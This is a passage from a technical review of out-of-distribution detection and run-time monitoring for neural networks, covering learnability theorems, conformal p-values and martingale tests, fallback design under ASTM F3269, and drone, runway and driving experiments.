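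The argument about uncertainty rests on cases like the ImageNet photographs with several objects, which are familiar but hard to label, and the striped textures, which are unfamiliar but get confident labels. Such cases are common. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, an output-score threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images also accepted, on average, more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

Some researchers hope to avoid this problem by measuring epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right parameters for the network given limited data. They expect it to grow for inputs far from the training data. Li and colleagues object that it shrinks as familiar data grows and would vanish everywhere if that data were unlimited, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist. They tested this with a classifier for airplanes, dogs and trucks whose last layer tracked this uncertainty,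 and detection got worse with more training images. The experiment covered only one layer, so uncertainty estimates for a whole network may remain useful with larger amounts of data.

In one of the paper's examples, a language network called BART learned from the MultiNLI dataset to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, with 96.3% accuracy. Li and colleagues then gave it sentence pairs from two other datasets, SNLI and QNLI. At the same kind of threshold, a check on the output scores accepted more than 95% of the SNLI pairs and more than 92% of the QNLI pairs, which is about as good as chance at detecting novelty. However, SNLI has the same task and the same three labels as MultiNLI, so the network may have answered many of its pairs correctly, and accepting them may have done little harm. Accepting the QNLI pairs is more worrying because QNLI has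 a different task, which is to judge whether a sentence contains the answer to a question.

Whether an out-of-distribution score has failed depends on what it is used for. A novelty detector should not flag a familiar photograph that shows several objects, but an error monitor probably should, because the network is more likely to misclassify it. Confident labels for striped textures are a failure for both purposes, because none of the known classes is correct.

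### What the theorems rule out

In *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021) prove that no detector that scores one input at a time can beat chance against every possible set of unfamiliar inputs, even if it uses exact knowledge of the familiar distribution. The proof constructs a distribution of different inputs that receive the same scores. For example, suppose a detector scores photographs by their average brightness. Replacing each photograph with a blank grey image of equal brightness leaves every score unchanged, so the detector's AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. The proof requires only that different inputs can share a score, as they can with practically any score for images.

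Some of the distributions that a detector misses contain no unfamiliar inputs. A fair die gives each face a probability of 1/6, so a score based on exact probabilities is the same for every throw. A loaded die that always lands on six has a different distribution, but a single six is not unusual. Only a monitor that examines many throws together could detect the change. The blank grey images are a more serious problem, because each one is unlike any familiar photograph.

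Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath also prove that no detector can be free of errors if some inputs can come from either distribution. If the two distributions do not overlap, an exact density model detects perfectly, because it gives every unfamiliar input a density of zero. They conclude that the density models that rated house numbers as more likely than animals and vehicles had estimated the density wrongly, since even an infinite collection of CIFAR-10 photographs should contain no house numbers. Li and colleagues give an example in which a bad density model detects better than an exact one, but the distributions in it overlap, so it does not contradict these results. The disagreement matters little to engineers, because no real model is exact, and Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath show that even small estimation errors can cause detection to fail.

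Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, study when an algorithm can learn a detector from familiar data alone. They define the risk of a detector as

*R* = (1 − *α*) × *R*_in + *α* × *R*_out

Here *R*_in is the average loss on familiar inputs, *R*_out is the average loss on unfamiliar ones, and *α* is the share of inputs in service that are unfamiliar, which the developers do not know. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible risk as its training data grows, at a guaranteed rate that holds for every pair of familiar and unfamiliar distributions in a stated collection.

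If the collection includes every possible pair, detection is not learnable. A simple case shows why overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is a problem. Suppose a fraction *α* of images are unfamiliar, and 10% of familiar images and 50% of unfamiliar ones are so foggy that they look the same. Rejecting all foggy images adds (1 − *α*) × 0.1 to the risk, and accepting them adds *α* × 0.5, so rejection is better only if *α* is above 1/6. The training images are all familiar, so they contain no information about *α*, and no single rule is best for values both above and below 1/6.

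Detection can remain impossible to learn even when familiar and unfamiliar inputs do not overlap. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) proves that this is so even if the detector can be any rule and the amount of data it needs can vary from case to case, which disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues. If unfamiliar inputs can lie arbitrarily close to familiar ones, any finite set of training examples is consistent with infinitely many boundaries between them.

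Detection becomes learnable under stronger assumptions:

| Assumption | Learnable from familiar data? | Proved by |
|---|---|---|
| Any distributions allowed | No | Fang and colleagues |
| No overlap | Not in general | Fang and colleagues; Garov and Chaudhuri |
| No overlap, finitely many possible inputs | Yes, with a large enough network | Fang and colleagues |
| No overlap, and a limit on how sharply the density of either the familiar or the unfamiliar inputs can change | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
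| A fixed minimum distance between familiar and unfamiliar inputs | Yes | Garov and Chaudhuri |
| Finitely many familiar distributions, inputs within a bounded region | Only if one rule is close to the best for familiar inputs and for every unfamiliar distribution allowed with them | Fang and colleagues |

For the smooth densities and the minimum distance, Garov and Chaudhuri can fix the amount of data in advance only if the familiar inputs also lie within a bounded region.

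Digital photographs technically fall under the case of finitely many inputs. But the number of possible 512-by-512-pixel colour images has about 1.9 million digits, so a guarantee that depends on ever more training data has little practical value.

Assuming that unfamiliar inputs always lie more than a distance *τ* from familiar ones gives a more useful result. Garov and Chaudhuri's algorithm accepts an input only if no permitted unfamiliar distribution could contain it, given the training examples. Under this assumption, that amounts to accepting every input within *τ* of a training example, much like a nearest-neighbour detector. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill the familiar region.

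Filling that region can take a lot of data. If *τ* is a tenth of each parameter's range, three parameters give a grid of 1,000 cells, while ten give 10 billion. The guarantee is realistic for a few sensor readings but not for raw pixels. Developers could measure distance between a network's features instead, but then the minimum distance may not exist, as with the dogs and cats above.

Measuring performance by AUROC, which does not depend on *α*, does not avoid the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove similar impossibility results for AUROC in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*.

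### What a stated domain changes

These theorems concern boundaries that an algorithm has to learn from examples. If engineers specify a limit on a parameter that the system can measure, the algorithm has no boundary to learn. The results above therefore do not affect the rule that rejects photographs taken from above 50 metres, although a faulty altitude reading can still make that rule fail.

The theorems do apply to conditions that nobody listed or no sensor measures. Stating an operational design domain (ODD) does not solve this, because an ODD describes only what lies inside it. Everything else could be outside, including blank grey images with the right brightness.

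Developers can also list the conditions they expect outside the domain, such as thick fog, a dirty lens or French signs. They are then in the situation described in the last row of the table, with one familiar distribution, a list of departures, and a need for a single rule that works nearly as well as possible for all of them. They can test a detector against each item on the list. The tests could support a claim that the detector rejects 99% of images taken in fog with visibility below 200 metres, but not a claim that it rejects 99% of all images unlike the training data.

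A safety margin can partly replace the minimum distance that the theory requires. If developers tested a drone's network from 15 to 55 metres but permitted its use only from 20 to 50, an input just outside the permitted range would still be within the tested one. The detector would then need to be reliable only for inputs further outside the permitted range.

Inputs whose content differs only slightly from the training data are harder to detect. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection may not be learnable when new classes closely resemble known ones, and they leave open the question of when it is feasible. A developer should therefore not expect a general guarantee that a detector will flag foreign signs that look almost British.

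### Rejecting an input without evidence

Guérin and colleagues count it as a failure when a monitor rejects an unfamiliar input that the model would have handled correctly. A safety engineer can still justify that rejection. Dario and colleagues describe this as a precautionary principle, under which an OOD monitor may reject inputs even when the model performs well on them. Hodge and colleagues agree that an unfamiliar input need not be unsafe, but point out that the safety case assumes an intended domain and cannot guarantee safety outside it.

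Whether a monitor should reject an unfamiliar input depends on the relative harm of accepting a wrong output and discarding a correct one. Suppose an undetected error does 20 times as much harm as a discarded correct output. If *e* is the probability that the output is wrong, the expected harm is 20 × *e* from accepting it and 1 − *e* from rejecting it, so rejection is better when *e* is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. The monitor should therefore accept inputs from tested conditions with an error rate of 1% and reject inputs from conditions where the network is right 90% of the time. If nobody has tested a condition, the developers cannot show that the error rate there is below 4.8%, even if it is.

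By the same calculation, the perfect novelty detector in the first example is worth having. It discards 350 correct outputs to stop 150 errors, and those errors would have done as much harm as discarding 3,000 outputs.

Replacing the out-of-distribution detector with an error monitor does not solve this problem. Developers have to measure the monitor's performance on labelled examples, so an input unlike those examples is outside the tested conditions of both the monitor and the network. In the runway experiment by Dario and colleagues, a monitor of the network's internal values missed most of the errors on corrupted images.

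For this reason, Dario and colleagues would reserve the name "OOD monitor" for detectors that examine the input or data about it, such as the aircraft's position. If an alarm comes from the network's features or outputs, engineers cannot tell whether the input was unfamiliar or the network misinterpreted a familiar one. Under this definition, most detectors in image benchmarks are error monitors, and developers should evaluate them on errors. The precautionary argument fits input-based detectors better because their decisions do not depend on how the network interprets the image.

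The argument does not justify rejecting a tested condition, such as the fog in the earlier example, just because the training set lacks it. Hodge and colleagues describe a robot that learned to avoid collisions in buildings with white ceilings. Black ceilings often make such a network uncertain, although ceiling colour is irrelevant to the task. Rejecting every image with a black ceiling is a reasonable precaution at first, but the developers should test the robot in such buildings and extend its validated domain if it passes.

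Precaution is also weaker where rejection is itself dangerous, as it is for an autonomous aircraft with no other way to detect traffic.

### What a safety argument must show

A novelty detector can limit the rate of undetected errors even if nobody knows how often the network fails on unfamiliar inputs. Let *u* be the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, *e*_in the network's error rate on familiar inputs and *m* the share of unfamiliar inputs that the detector accepts. The share of inputs that lead to an undetected error is then at most

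(1 − *u*) × *e*_in + *u* × *m*

The second term assumes the worst case, that the network is wrong on every unfamiliar input the detector accepts. In the person detector example, the network is wrong on 1% of familiar images, and 5% of all images are unfamiliar. Adding a novelty detector that misses 10% of the unfamiliar images reduces the limit from the 5.95% calculated earlier to 0.95% + 0.5% = 1.45%.

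The error rate on familiar inputs needs its own evidence, which comes from ordinary testing. A novelty detector may do little to reduce that rate, so a team whose network fails too often within its operating domain needs a better network or an error monitor.

The share of unfamiliar inputs depends on where and how operators use the system, so an estimate from one airfield or city may not hold at another. Hodge and colleagues cite earlier work that calls it a challenge to estimate the frequency and extent of such departures. Developers can make an estimate from similar systems' records before entry into service and correct it later from the system's own logs.

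The share of novelties missed is the hardest to establish, because it depends on which novelties occur. With the strong classifier that Rozumnyi and colleagues tested, the best detectors accepted as familiar 1.2% of plant photographs but 65% of the new classes that people had once mislabelled. If 5% of inputs are unfamiliar, the limit on undetected errors is about 1.0% using the first figure and 4.2% using the second. Developers therefore have to explain why their test novelties are at least as hard to detect as those the system will encounter. The theorems rule out a figure that holds for all novelties, so developers also have to state in the safety argument which kinds it covers and how the system handles the rest.

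AUROC does not appear in the formula. Hodge and colleagues likewise consider missing few novelties more important than a high AUROC in safety-critical systems, although they warn that too many false alarms slow the system and make operators distrust it. They also criticise researchers who treat a detector's accuracy as a measure of safety. A detector that is right 99% of the time can still allow serious accidents in the remaining 1%.

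Engineers have to trace the network's errors through the whole system to find out whether they cause harm. If DLR's network overlooks a person in one frame while the drone is still high above the landing site, later frames may correct the mistake. If it overlooks the same person throughout the final descent, the drone may land on them. Both cases could start with the detector missing the same unfamiliar input, so the safety argument has to cover how long an error lasts and what else could stop the landing.

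## Thresholds, false alarms and fallback systems

Suppose the novelty detector on a drone like DLR's gives one photograph a score of 0.62 during a landing. The monitor flags the photograph if that score is above a set threshold. If it does, the drone needs another way to land safely or stay in the air.

### Setting a threshold from held-out inputs

Torens and colleagues set the cut-offs for DLR's drone by fitting a distribution to each image property of the training photographs and looking for the point beyond which they had too few photographs to trust the network. Four separate cut-offs, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, could together flag up to 20% of familiar photographs. So the team also combined the properties into a Mahalanobis distance, which needs only one cut-off. A stricter cut-off should make the remaining detections more accurate, but it leaves the drone without a person detector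 more often.

Training inputs are a poor basis for setting the threshold if the detector has learned from them. An autoencoder usually reconstructs its training images better than new ones, so a threshold that flags 5% of the training images may flag a much larger share of new in-distribution images. Developers can avoid this by keeping some in-distribution inputs out of training as a calibration set and using their scores to set the threshold.

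Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, show how to turn almost any novelty score into a *p*-value with a guaranteed false-alarm rate. For a new input with score *s* and a calibration set of *n* inputs:

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ *s*) / (*n* + 1)

If three of 99 calibration photographs score 0.62 or higher, a new photograph that scores 0.62 has a *p*-value of 4/100, or 0.04. A monitor that flags *p*-values of 0.05 or less would flag it.

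To see why this limits false alarms, suppose the new photograph comes from the same distribution as the other 99. It is then equally likely to have any rank among the 100, from the highest score to the lowest. Its *p*-value is at most 0.05 only if it ranks in the top five, which has a probability of 5%. In general, for a familiar input and any *t* between 0 and 1:

P(*p* ≤ *t*) ≤ *t*

This holds for any distribution of scores, and ties only reduce the number of flags. With *n* calibration inputs, the smallest possible *p*-value is 1/(*n* + 1), so a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 requires at least 999 calibration inputs.

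The 5% false-alarm rate is an average over all the calibration sets the developers might have collected, so the rate for the one they have may differ. With 99 photographs, the actual rate has a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points around 5%, and with 999, about 0.7 points. Bates and colleagues also construct more cautious *p*-values, whose guarantee holds for a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 95%. A detector that uses them may miss more novelties.

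### What the guarantee assumes

The rank argument requires the calibration inputs and the new input to be exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but photographs from summer flights and one from a winter flight are not, nor are consecutive video frames mixed with frames from other flights. A low *p*-value can therefore mean that the input is unfamiliar, that it is familiar but rare, or that the inputs were not exchangeable.

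The false-alarm guarantee does not limit how many novel inputs the detector misses, because its derivation uses no information about unfamiliar inputs. A detector that ignored the photograph and output a random number would still have a false-alarm rate of 5%, but it would catch only 5% of novel inputs.

Developers can reverse the calculation if they have inputs on which the network is known to fail. They score these inputs and set the threshold low enough to flag nearly all of them. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) adapts conformal methods in this way, so that a monitor triggers with high probability when a robot's perception fails at any point in a run. This requires correct answers for the calibration runs, and new failures have to resemble the recorded ones. The runs also depend on the controller used to collect them, so a new controller could weaken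 the guarantee even in the same environment.

### How many flags are right

A camera that takes 10 photographs a second takes 36,000 an hour. If the monitor judges each photograph alone, a false-alarm rate of 5% produces about 1,800 false flags an hour, or one every two seconds. To average one false flag an hour, the monitor would need a false-alarm rate of one in 36,000 and a calibration set of at least 35,999 photographs.

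Most flags can also be wrong when novelties are rare. Suppose a text system receives a million requests, 1% of them outside its domain, and its detector catches 95% of those with a false-alarm rate of 5%:

| | Outside the domain | Inside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,500 | 49,500 |
| Accepted | 500 | 940,500 |

Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flags, or 16%, are correct. If the fallback is a human reviewer, about five in six requests they see do not need review. The monitor is still useful because it reduces the share of outside requests among those accepted from 1% to about 0.05%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 1% would make about half the flags correct if the detector still caught 95% of outside requests, but a threshold that raises fewer false alarms usually catches fewer of them.

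The share of alarms that are right therefore depends on the test data as well as the detector. *Towards Multi-timescale Online Monitoring of AI Models* (Kaakai and Raffi, 2023) reports an independent test of a monitor for a network that inspects welds in a Renault factory. On 11,000 images, the monitor caught 90% to 100% of images with substantial blur or bad lighting, depending on the defect, and 68% to 79% of its alarms were right. In a factory where such images were rarer than in the test, a smaller share of alarms would be right.

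Reviewers who go through a day's logs can control this share directly. Bates and colleagues prove that conformal *p*-values work with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way to limit the expected share of flags that are false to a chosen level *q*. The procedure sorts all *m* *p*-values, finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th smallest is at most *q* × *k*/*m*, and flags those *k* inputs. To flag 10,000 of a million requests with *q* at 10%, the 10,000th smallest *p*-value must be at most 0.001. The procedure needs all the *p*-values before it flags anything, so in this form it cannot be used for real-time decisions such as stopping a drone from landing.

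### Evidence from several inputs

Kaakai and Raffi argue that a monitor can often wait for more evidence before it acts, because one wrong output rarely causes an accident if engineers have designed the system so that no single failure can cause one.

The simplest approach is to count flags. Suppose a monitor raises an alarm only if it has flagged more than 12 of the last 50 photographs. If it wrongly flags 5% of ordinary photographs, it will flag 2.5 out of 50 on average. If the photographs were independent, the chance of it flagging 13 or more would be less than one in a million. If dirt on the lens causes the monitor to flag 80% of photographs, the alarm comes after about 16 photographs, or 1.6 seconds at 10 photographs a second.

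Counting ignores how unusual each photograph is. A martingale test uses this information by treating detection as a bet that the *p*-values are not evenly spread between 0 and 1, as they should be for familiar inputs. *Retrain or not retrain* (2021) describes the method as gambling with a starting capital of 1. In one version, the power martingale, each new input multiplies the capital by

*ε* × *p*^(*ε* − 1)

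where *ε* is a fixed number between 0 and 1. If *ε* is 0.5, the factor is 0.5/√*p*. A *p*-value of 0.01 multiplies the capital by 5, a *p*-value of 0.25 leaves it unchanged, and a *p*-value of 1 halves it.

For familiar inputs, the average factor is exactly 1, so the expected capital stays at 1. Because the capital also can't become negative, the chance of its ever reaching 100 is at most 1%, which limits false alarms however long the run lasts. This guarantee requires independent *p*-values. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) notes that the *p*-values are independent in an ideal version of the method that keeps updating its comparison set.

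With a limit of 100, three inputs with *p*-values of 0.01 trigger an alarm, since 5³ is 125. If the inputs are only slightly unusual, with *p*-values of 0.15, it takes 19 to trigger one. So the test can detect a change that no single input would reveal at the 5% level, but it needs more inputs to do so.

The capital also tends to shrink while conditions are normal. With *ε* at 0.5, it typically falls to about four billionths after 100 familiar inputs, and an alarm then takes 15 inputs, instead of three, with *p*-values of 0.01. Practical detectors therefore restart the bet or use only recent inputs, so the 1% limit no longer covers the whole run.

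*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents such tests as a way to detect a distribution shift after deployment. They need fewer assumptions than classical tests for a sudden change. According to *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (2017), the classical tests rely on strong assumptions about the data before and after the change, and engineers usually don't know what the change will look like.

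### A detector for emergency braking

Cai and Koutsoukos (2020), in *Real-time Out-of-distribution Detection in Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, tested martingale detectors in a driving simulator. A network estimated the distance to a stopped car from camera images 20 times a second, and another learned component used the estimate to brake. The training images covered rain levels from 0 to 20 on a scale of 100. In one run with heavier rain, the distance estimate was wrong by almost 11 metres and the car crashed.

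One detector used a type of autoencoder to generate several variations of each image and calculated a *p*-value for each variation. It combined these *p*-values into a martingale and added up the martingale's values over time, subtracting a constant to keep the total low in normal conditions. The other detector used a network trained to map familiar images close to a central point. It calculated one *p*-value per image from the distance to that point, then calculated the martingale over the last 5, 10 or 20 images.

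In 200 simulated runs, neither detector missed any of the 92 in which the rain exceeded 20. The table gives the results for the second detector with two alarm limits for each window:

| Images in window | Alarm limit | False alarms in 108 familiar runs | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 8 | 2 | 15.1 images (0.76 s) |
| 5 | 9 | 1 | 20.9 images (1.04 s) |
| 10 | 12 | 1 | 14.4 images (0.72 s) |
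| 10 | 14 | 0 | 17.8 images (0.89 s) |
| 20 | 16 | 1 | 12.0 images (0.60 s) |
| 20 | 17 | 0 | 13.3 images (0.66 s) |

For each window, the higher limit reduced false alarms but increased the delay. The longest window had the fewest false alarms and the shortest delay, probably because the rain increased gradually and then stayed heavy. At 95 km/h, a car travels about 17 metres in 0.66 seconds, about a sixth of the roughly 100 metres at which the runs began.

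These false-alarm rates were measured and are not mathematically guaranteed. Consecutive images are not independent, and Cai and Koutsoukos acknowledge that a martingale over the whole sequence would keep growing even in familiar conditions. The autoencoder version has a similar weakness because all its variations come from one image, so a harmless oddity can produce many low *p*-values at once. In one run under familiar conditions, this happened when the autoencoder reconstructed a speed-limit sign badly.

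Computing time also matters. With 20 variations per image, the autoencoder version took about 75 milliseconds on a desktop computer, longer than the 50 milliseconds between images. The other detector took about 2 milliseconds.

### Tests on batches

A batch test checks whether a group of inputs came from the familiar distribution. If a monitor normally flags 5% of inputs, it should flag about 50 in a batch of 1,000, with a standard deviation of about 7 if the inputs are independent. A change that raises the rate to 10% would produce about 100 flags, which is very strong evidence of a shift even though the monitor still accepts 90% of the inputs. However, at 10 photographs a second, the batch takes 100 seconds to collect.

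Standard batch tests can raise too many false alarms with conformal *p*-values. Fisher's method adds up −2 log *p* over the batch and compares the total with a threshold that assumes the *p*-values are independent. But conformal *p*-values share a calibration set, so if its photographs happen to be unusually plain, every *p*-value in the batch tends to be too low. Bates and colleagues prove that for large batches three times the size of the calibration set, a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% becomes 20.5%. By the same formula, the rate is about 5.8% when the batch is a tenth the size of the calibration set. Developers can correct the test for this or collect more calibration data.

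### Handing over control

EASA's mitigation objectives ask applicants to consider an extra layer of protection, and the American standards body ASTM describes how to build one. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), usually known as F3269, calls the approach run-time assurance. It divides the system into five parts, shown here with an illustrative design for the landing-site drone:

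| Part | Job | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Does the task, without the evidence that normal certification requires | The person-detecting network |
| Input manager | Checks data before the other parts use it | Compares two altitude readings |
| Safety monitor | Looks for misbehaviour and chooses which output to use | Domain rules and the novelty detector |
| Switch | Passes on the chosen output | Uses or discards the network's result |
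| Recovery function | Keeps the aircraft in a safe state | Climbs and flies to another landing site |

The safety monitor in F3269 checks the behaviour of the complex function, the aircraft or both. Torens and colleagues extend the design to check the network's inputs as well, and say that earlier work on run-time assurance had rarely discussed input monitoring.

*ASTM F3269*, a paper by Nagarajan, Kannan and other members of the group that revised the standard, explains that every part except the complex function needs the assurance level normally required for that function's job. Meeting that level is feasible for an altitude rule or a brightness check, but much harder for a detector that is itself a neural network.

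The standard is also meant to let developers update the complex function without repeating the whole certification. A novelty detector makes this harder, because they must recalibrate it whenever they retrain the network on new photographs.

The most useful idea for an operating domain is "coverage", which means that for every condition in which the complex function will operate, the designers need a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing, they have to add it or prohibit operation in that condition. For example, a drone with a detector for thick fog may fly in thick fog only if it can also land or leave safely in it.

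### Compiling a domain into a monitor

Engineers can generate the rule-based part of the monitor automatically from the stated domain. Torens, Gupta and colleagues do this with RTLola, a language for describing conditions on streams of sensor data, in *From Operational Design Domain to Runtime Monitoring of AI-based Aviation Systems*. An engineer enters the limits in a graphical tool, which exports them as a structured text file. For the person detector, the file includes altitude warnings at 25 and 45 metres, 5 metres inside the limits. A program then turns each limit into an RTLola "trigger", a condition that raises an alarm when it is true.

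Engineers still have to match each domain parameter to a sensor reading by hand. For example, one drone's log recorded altitude in millimetres above sea level, while the domain used metres above the ground. The permitted range of 20 to 50 metres therefore became 200 to 230 metres in the generated monitor, which implies that the ground was 180 metres above sea level. When the team tested its monitors on logs from real flights and a simulated Boeing 737, the monitors detected the limit violations. If a sensor fails in flight, the monitor cannot determine whether the system is inside its domain.

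RTLola can also combine readings over time. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2020), in *RTLola Cleared for Take-Off*, describe a trigger that warns of unreliable positioning if the drone has had fewer than nine satellites in range more than 12 times within five seconds. The same pattern would work for a novelty score:

```
input score: Float64
output unfamiliar: UInt8 := Int(score > 0.5)
trigger @1Hz unfamiliar.aggregate(over: 5s, using: Σ) > 12
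  "Do not rely on the person detector"
```

The second line marks each unfamiliar photograph with a 1, and once a second the trigger adds up the marks from the last five seconds. At 10 photographs a second, this is the counting rule described above, with up to a second of extra delay.

RTLola's main advantage is that engineers can analyse the monitor before the flight. *A Tutorial on Stream-based Monitoring* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2025) explains that the software rejects circular definitions that have no clear result and calculates how much memory the monitor needs. For a large DLR helicopter, the 2020 project put the monitor on a separate programmable chip so that it could not take processing time or memory from the flight software. Each of the monitor's three sets of rules needed at most 600 bytes of memory and about 2.1 watts. These guarantees about how the monitor runs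 do not show that 0.5 is the right threshold for the novelty score.

### Margins and the return of control

A monitor has to act before the system reaches its limit, because detection and recovery take time. Suppose one drone follows another at a closing speed of up to 10 m/s, can slow down by 2 m/s every second and must stay at least 10 metres away. It needs 25 metres to match the leader's speed. If the monitor checks the distance every half second, the drone could close another 5 metres before the monitor reacts, so the monitor should switch to braking at 40 metres. Waiting two more seconds for evidence would raise that threshold to 60 metres.

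Slagel, White and colleagues (2024), in *A Verification Framework for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous UAS*, prove the safety of similar examples with software that checks mathematical proofs. The untrusted controller can be a black box, but the proof needs three things:

- The system starts in a safe state.
- The monitor checks often enough that the system is still safe, and the fallback can still keep it safe, when the monitor detects a problem.
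- The fallback keeps the system safe from then on.

The second condition is hard to prove for a novelty detector, because a sudden change leaves no warning region between familiar and unfamiliar photographs. *Runtime Monitors for Operational Design Domains of Black-Box ML-Models* proposes learning a monitor that predicts from a sequence of observations whether a system is about to leave its domain. Such a monitor could provide some margin when the change is gradual.

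The monitor also needs a rule for returning control to the network. With a single limit of 50 metres, a drone hovering near that height could switch back and forth several times a second as its altitude reading fluctuates, which engineers call "chattering". A common solution is to use two limits, such as rejecting the network's output above 50 metres and accepting it again only below 45.

A waiting period can also prevent chattering, but it makes each false alarm keep the network out of use for longer. Suppose a monitor switches to the fallback after every flag and returns control after 30 photographs in a row without one. With a false-alarm rate of 5% and independent photographs, the network would run for about two seconds at a time, on average, and then be out of use for more than seven. Even in familiar conditions, it would be in use only about a fifth of the time.

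Sometimes the fallback should keep control until the flight ends. The first edition of F3269, from 2017, called this terminal recovery and distinguished it from temporary recovery. It also treated repeated recoveries in one mission as a possible sign that the complex function was not working properly. With a novelty detector, they could also mean that the threshold is too strict or that conditions at the site have changed, so engineers should check the logs before the next flight.

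### A fallback that works in the same conditions

A flag makes a system safer only if a person or another system responds to it. In DLR's flight tests, a "safety switch" classified the network's detections as trustworthy only if both the domain monitor and the novelty detector accepted the frame. It then marked the result on a video for an operator on the ground, so a flag could prevent a bad landing only if someone noticed it and acted.

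The fallback also has to work in the conditions that caused the flag. If fog makes the drone's photographs unfamiliar, a remote pilot watching the same camera feed may not see people on the landing site either. Climbing away is safer, provided the drone has enough battery and can detect other aircraft without the camera. Nagarajan and colleagues describe another DLR project in which a cargo drone ends its flight at once if it leaves its permitted area. This is acceptable because its route keeps it over unpopulated land, but the same fallback could kill people in a city.

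Human fallbacks can fail when many systems need help at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, traffic lights went dark across major streets. Waymo's driverless cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes send a request for human confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a surge of requests created a backlog and that the delays added to the congestion. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the power cut also disrupted mobile networks, so the same event increased the need for remote help and put the connection to it at risk.

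In a hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, if each car needs an operator's help for one minute every 10 hours, two operators can cover the average load. If a power cut means that every car needs that help once every five minutes, the fleet needs 200 operators. Staffing for the average load would be enough only if the cars' requests were independent, but a change in conditions affects many cars at once. The cars therefore need a fallback that works without an operator, such as pulling over where they do not block the road.

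## What flight, runway and road experiments found

In October 2022, the DLR team made twelve flights at Cochstedt airfield to see how its monitors affected the landing-site drone's person detector. The team used mannequins so that the drone never had to fly over people. All flights followed the same waypoints, but on six the team deliberately exceeded at least one of the network's limits. One of these flights was at 80 metres, another was at 10 metres, two were at 15 m/s, and two had the camera tilted by 45 degrees.

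Torens and colleagues randomly picked 587 of the camera's 6,993 photographs, marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand and compared the marks with the network's detections. A detection counted as correct if the area its box shared with a hand-drawn box was at least half of the total area the two boxes covered. This ratio is called intersection over union (IoU). Precision is the share of detections that are correct, and recall is the share of mannequins that the network found.

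| | All photographs | Photographs inside the ODD |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall | 0.51 | 0.87 |

This gain came from the limits on altitude, speed and camera angle, not from the novelty detector. Its size also depends on the flight plan. Half of the flights were outside the limits, so there were many bad photographs to discard. An operator who rarely flies outside the limits would gain much less. The paper does not report how many photographs remained after filtering, a number that would show how often the monitor leaves the drone without a person detector.

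Even inside the limits, the network missed 13% of the mannequins in any one photograph. It can process up to 15 photographs a second while the drone hovers, so it gets several chances to find each person. But if it misses someone because of their pose or the background, it will probably miss them in the next photograph too.

### Tape on the lens

Torens and colleagues tested the novelty detector on one fault, a blurred image, which they produced on the last flight by sticking three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 m/s with the camera pointing straight down, so the flight satisfied the limits on altitude, speed and angle.

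Only one of the detector's four image properties distinguished images with the tape from images without it. The share of the image made up of edges was at most 0.01 with the tape and at least 0.1 without it, so any threshold between those values would have separated the two groups perfectly. Brightness, saturation and entropy (a stand-in for contrast) had similar values in both groups.

The result is clear, but it covers only one fault at one severity. The team did not report how well the network found mannequins through the tape, so the experiment does not show how many errors the flag would have prevented. The flags also could not change the flight, because the team had not yet connected the monitors to the autopilot.

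### Three monitors on a runway detector

Dario and colleagues tested a rule-based monitor, a novelty detector and an error monitor on the same network and measured all three by the errors they caught. The network finds the runway in an image taken during landing. The team trained it on 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways, after removing the 36% of the original images that lay outside the specified landing approach. The main test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways.

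An output counted as wrong if the network missed the runway or drew any box with an IoU below 0.7. As before, safety gain is the share of all images where the runtime check caught an error, residual hazard is the share where it missed one, and availability cost is the share where it rejected a correct output.

Safety gain and residual hazard always add up to the network's own error rate, which was 20.2% here. The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the landing approach. The OOD monitor used the same four image properties as DLR's and rejected an image if any was extreme. The OMS monitor was a box monitor based only on the network's correct detections. The table's last column, calculated from the others, gives the error rate among the images the monitors accepted.

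| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 20.2% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 4.6% | 15.6% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| OOD | 4.1% | 16.1% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 4.0% | 16.2% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| ODD + OOD | 7.4% | 12.7% | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| ODD + OMS | 7.4% | 12.7% | 20.3% | 17.6% |
| OOD + OMS | 7.1% | 13.1% | 20.2% | 18.0% |
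| All three | 9.7% | 10.5% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

With all three monitors, undetected errors fell from 20.2% to 10.5% of all images, but the monitors also rejected images that the network had handled correctly, which made up 31.1% of all images. The network was still wrong on 17.7% of the images the monitors accepted.

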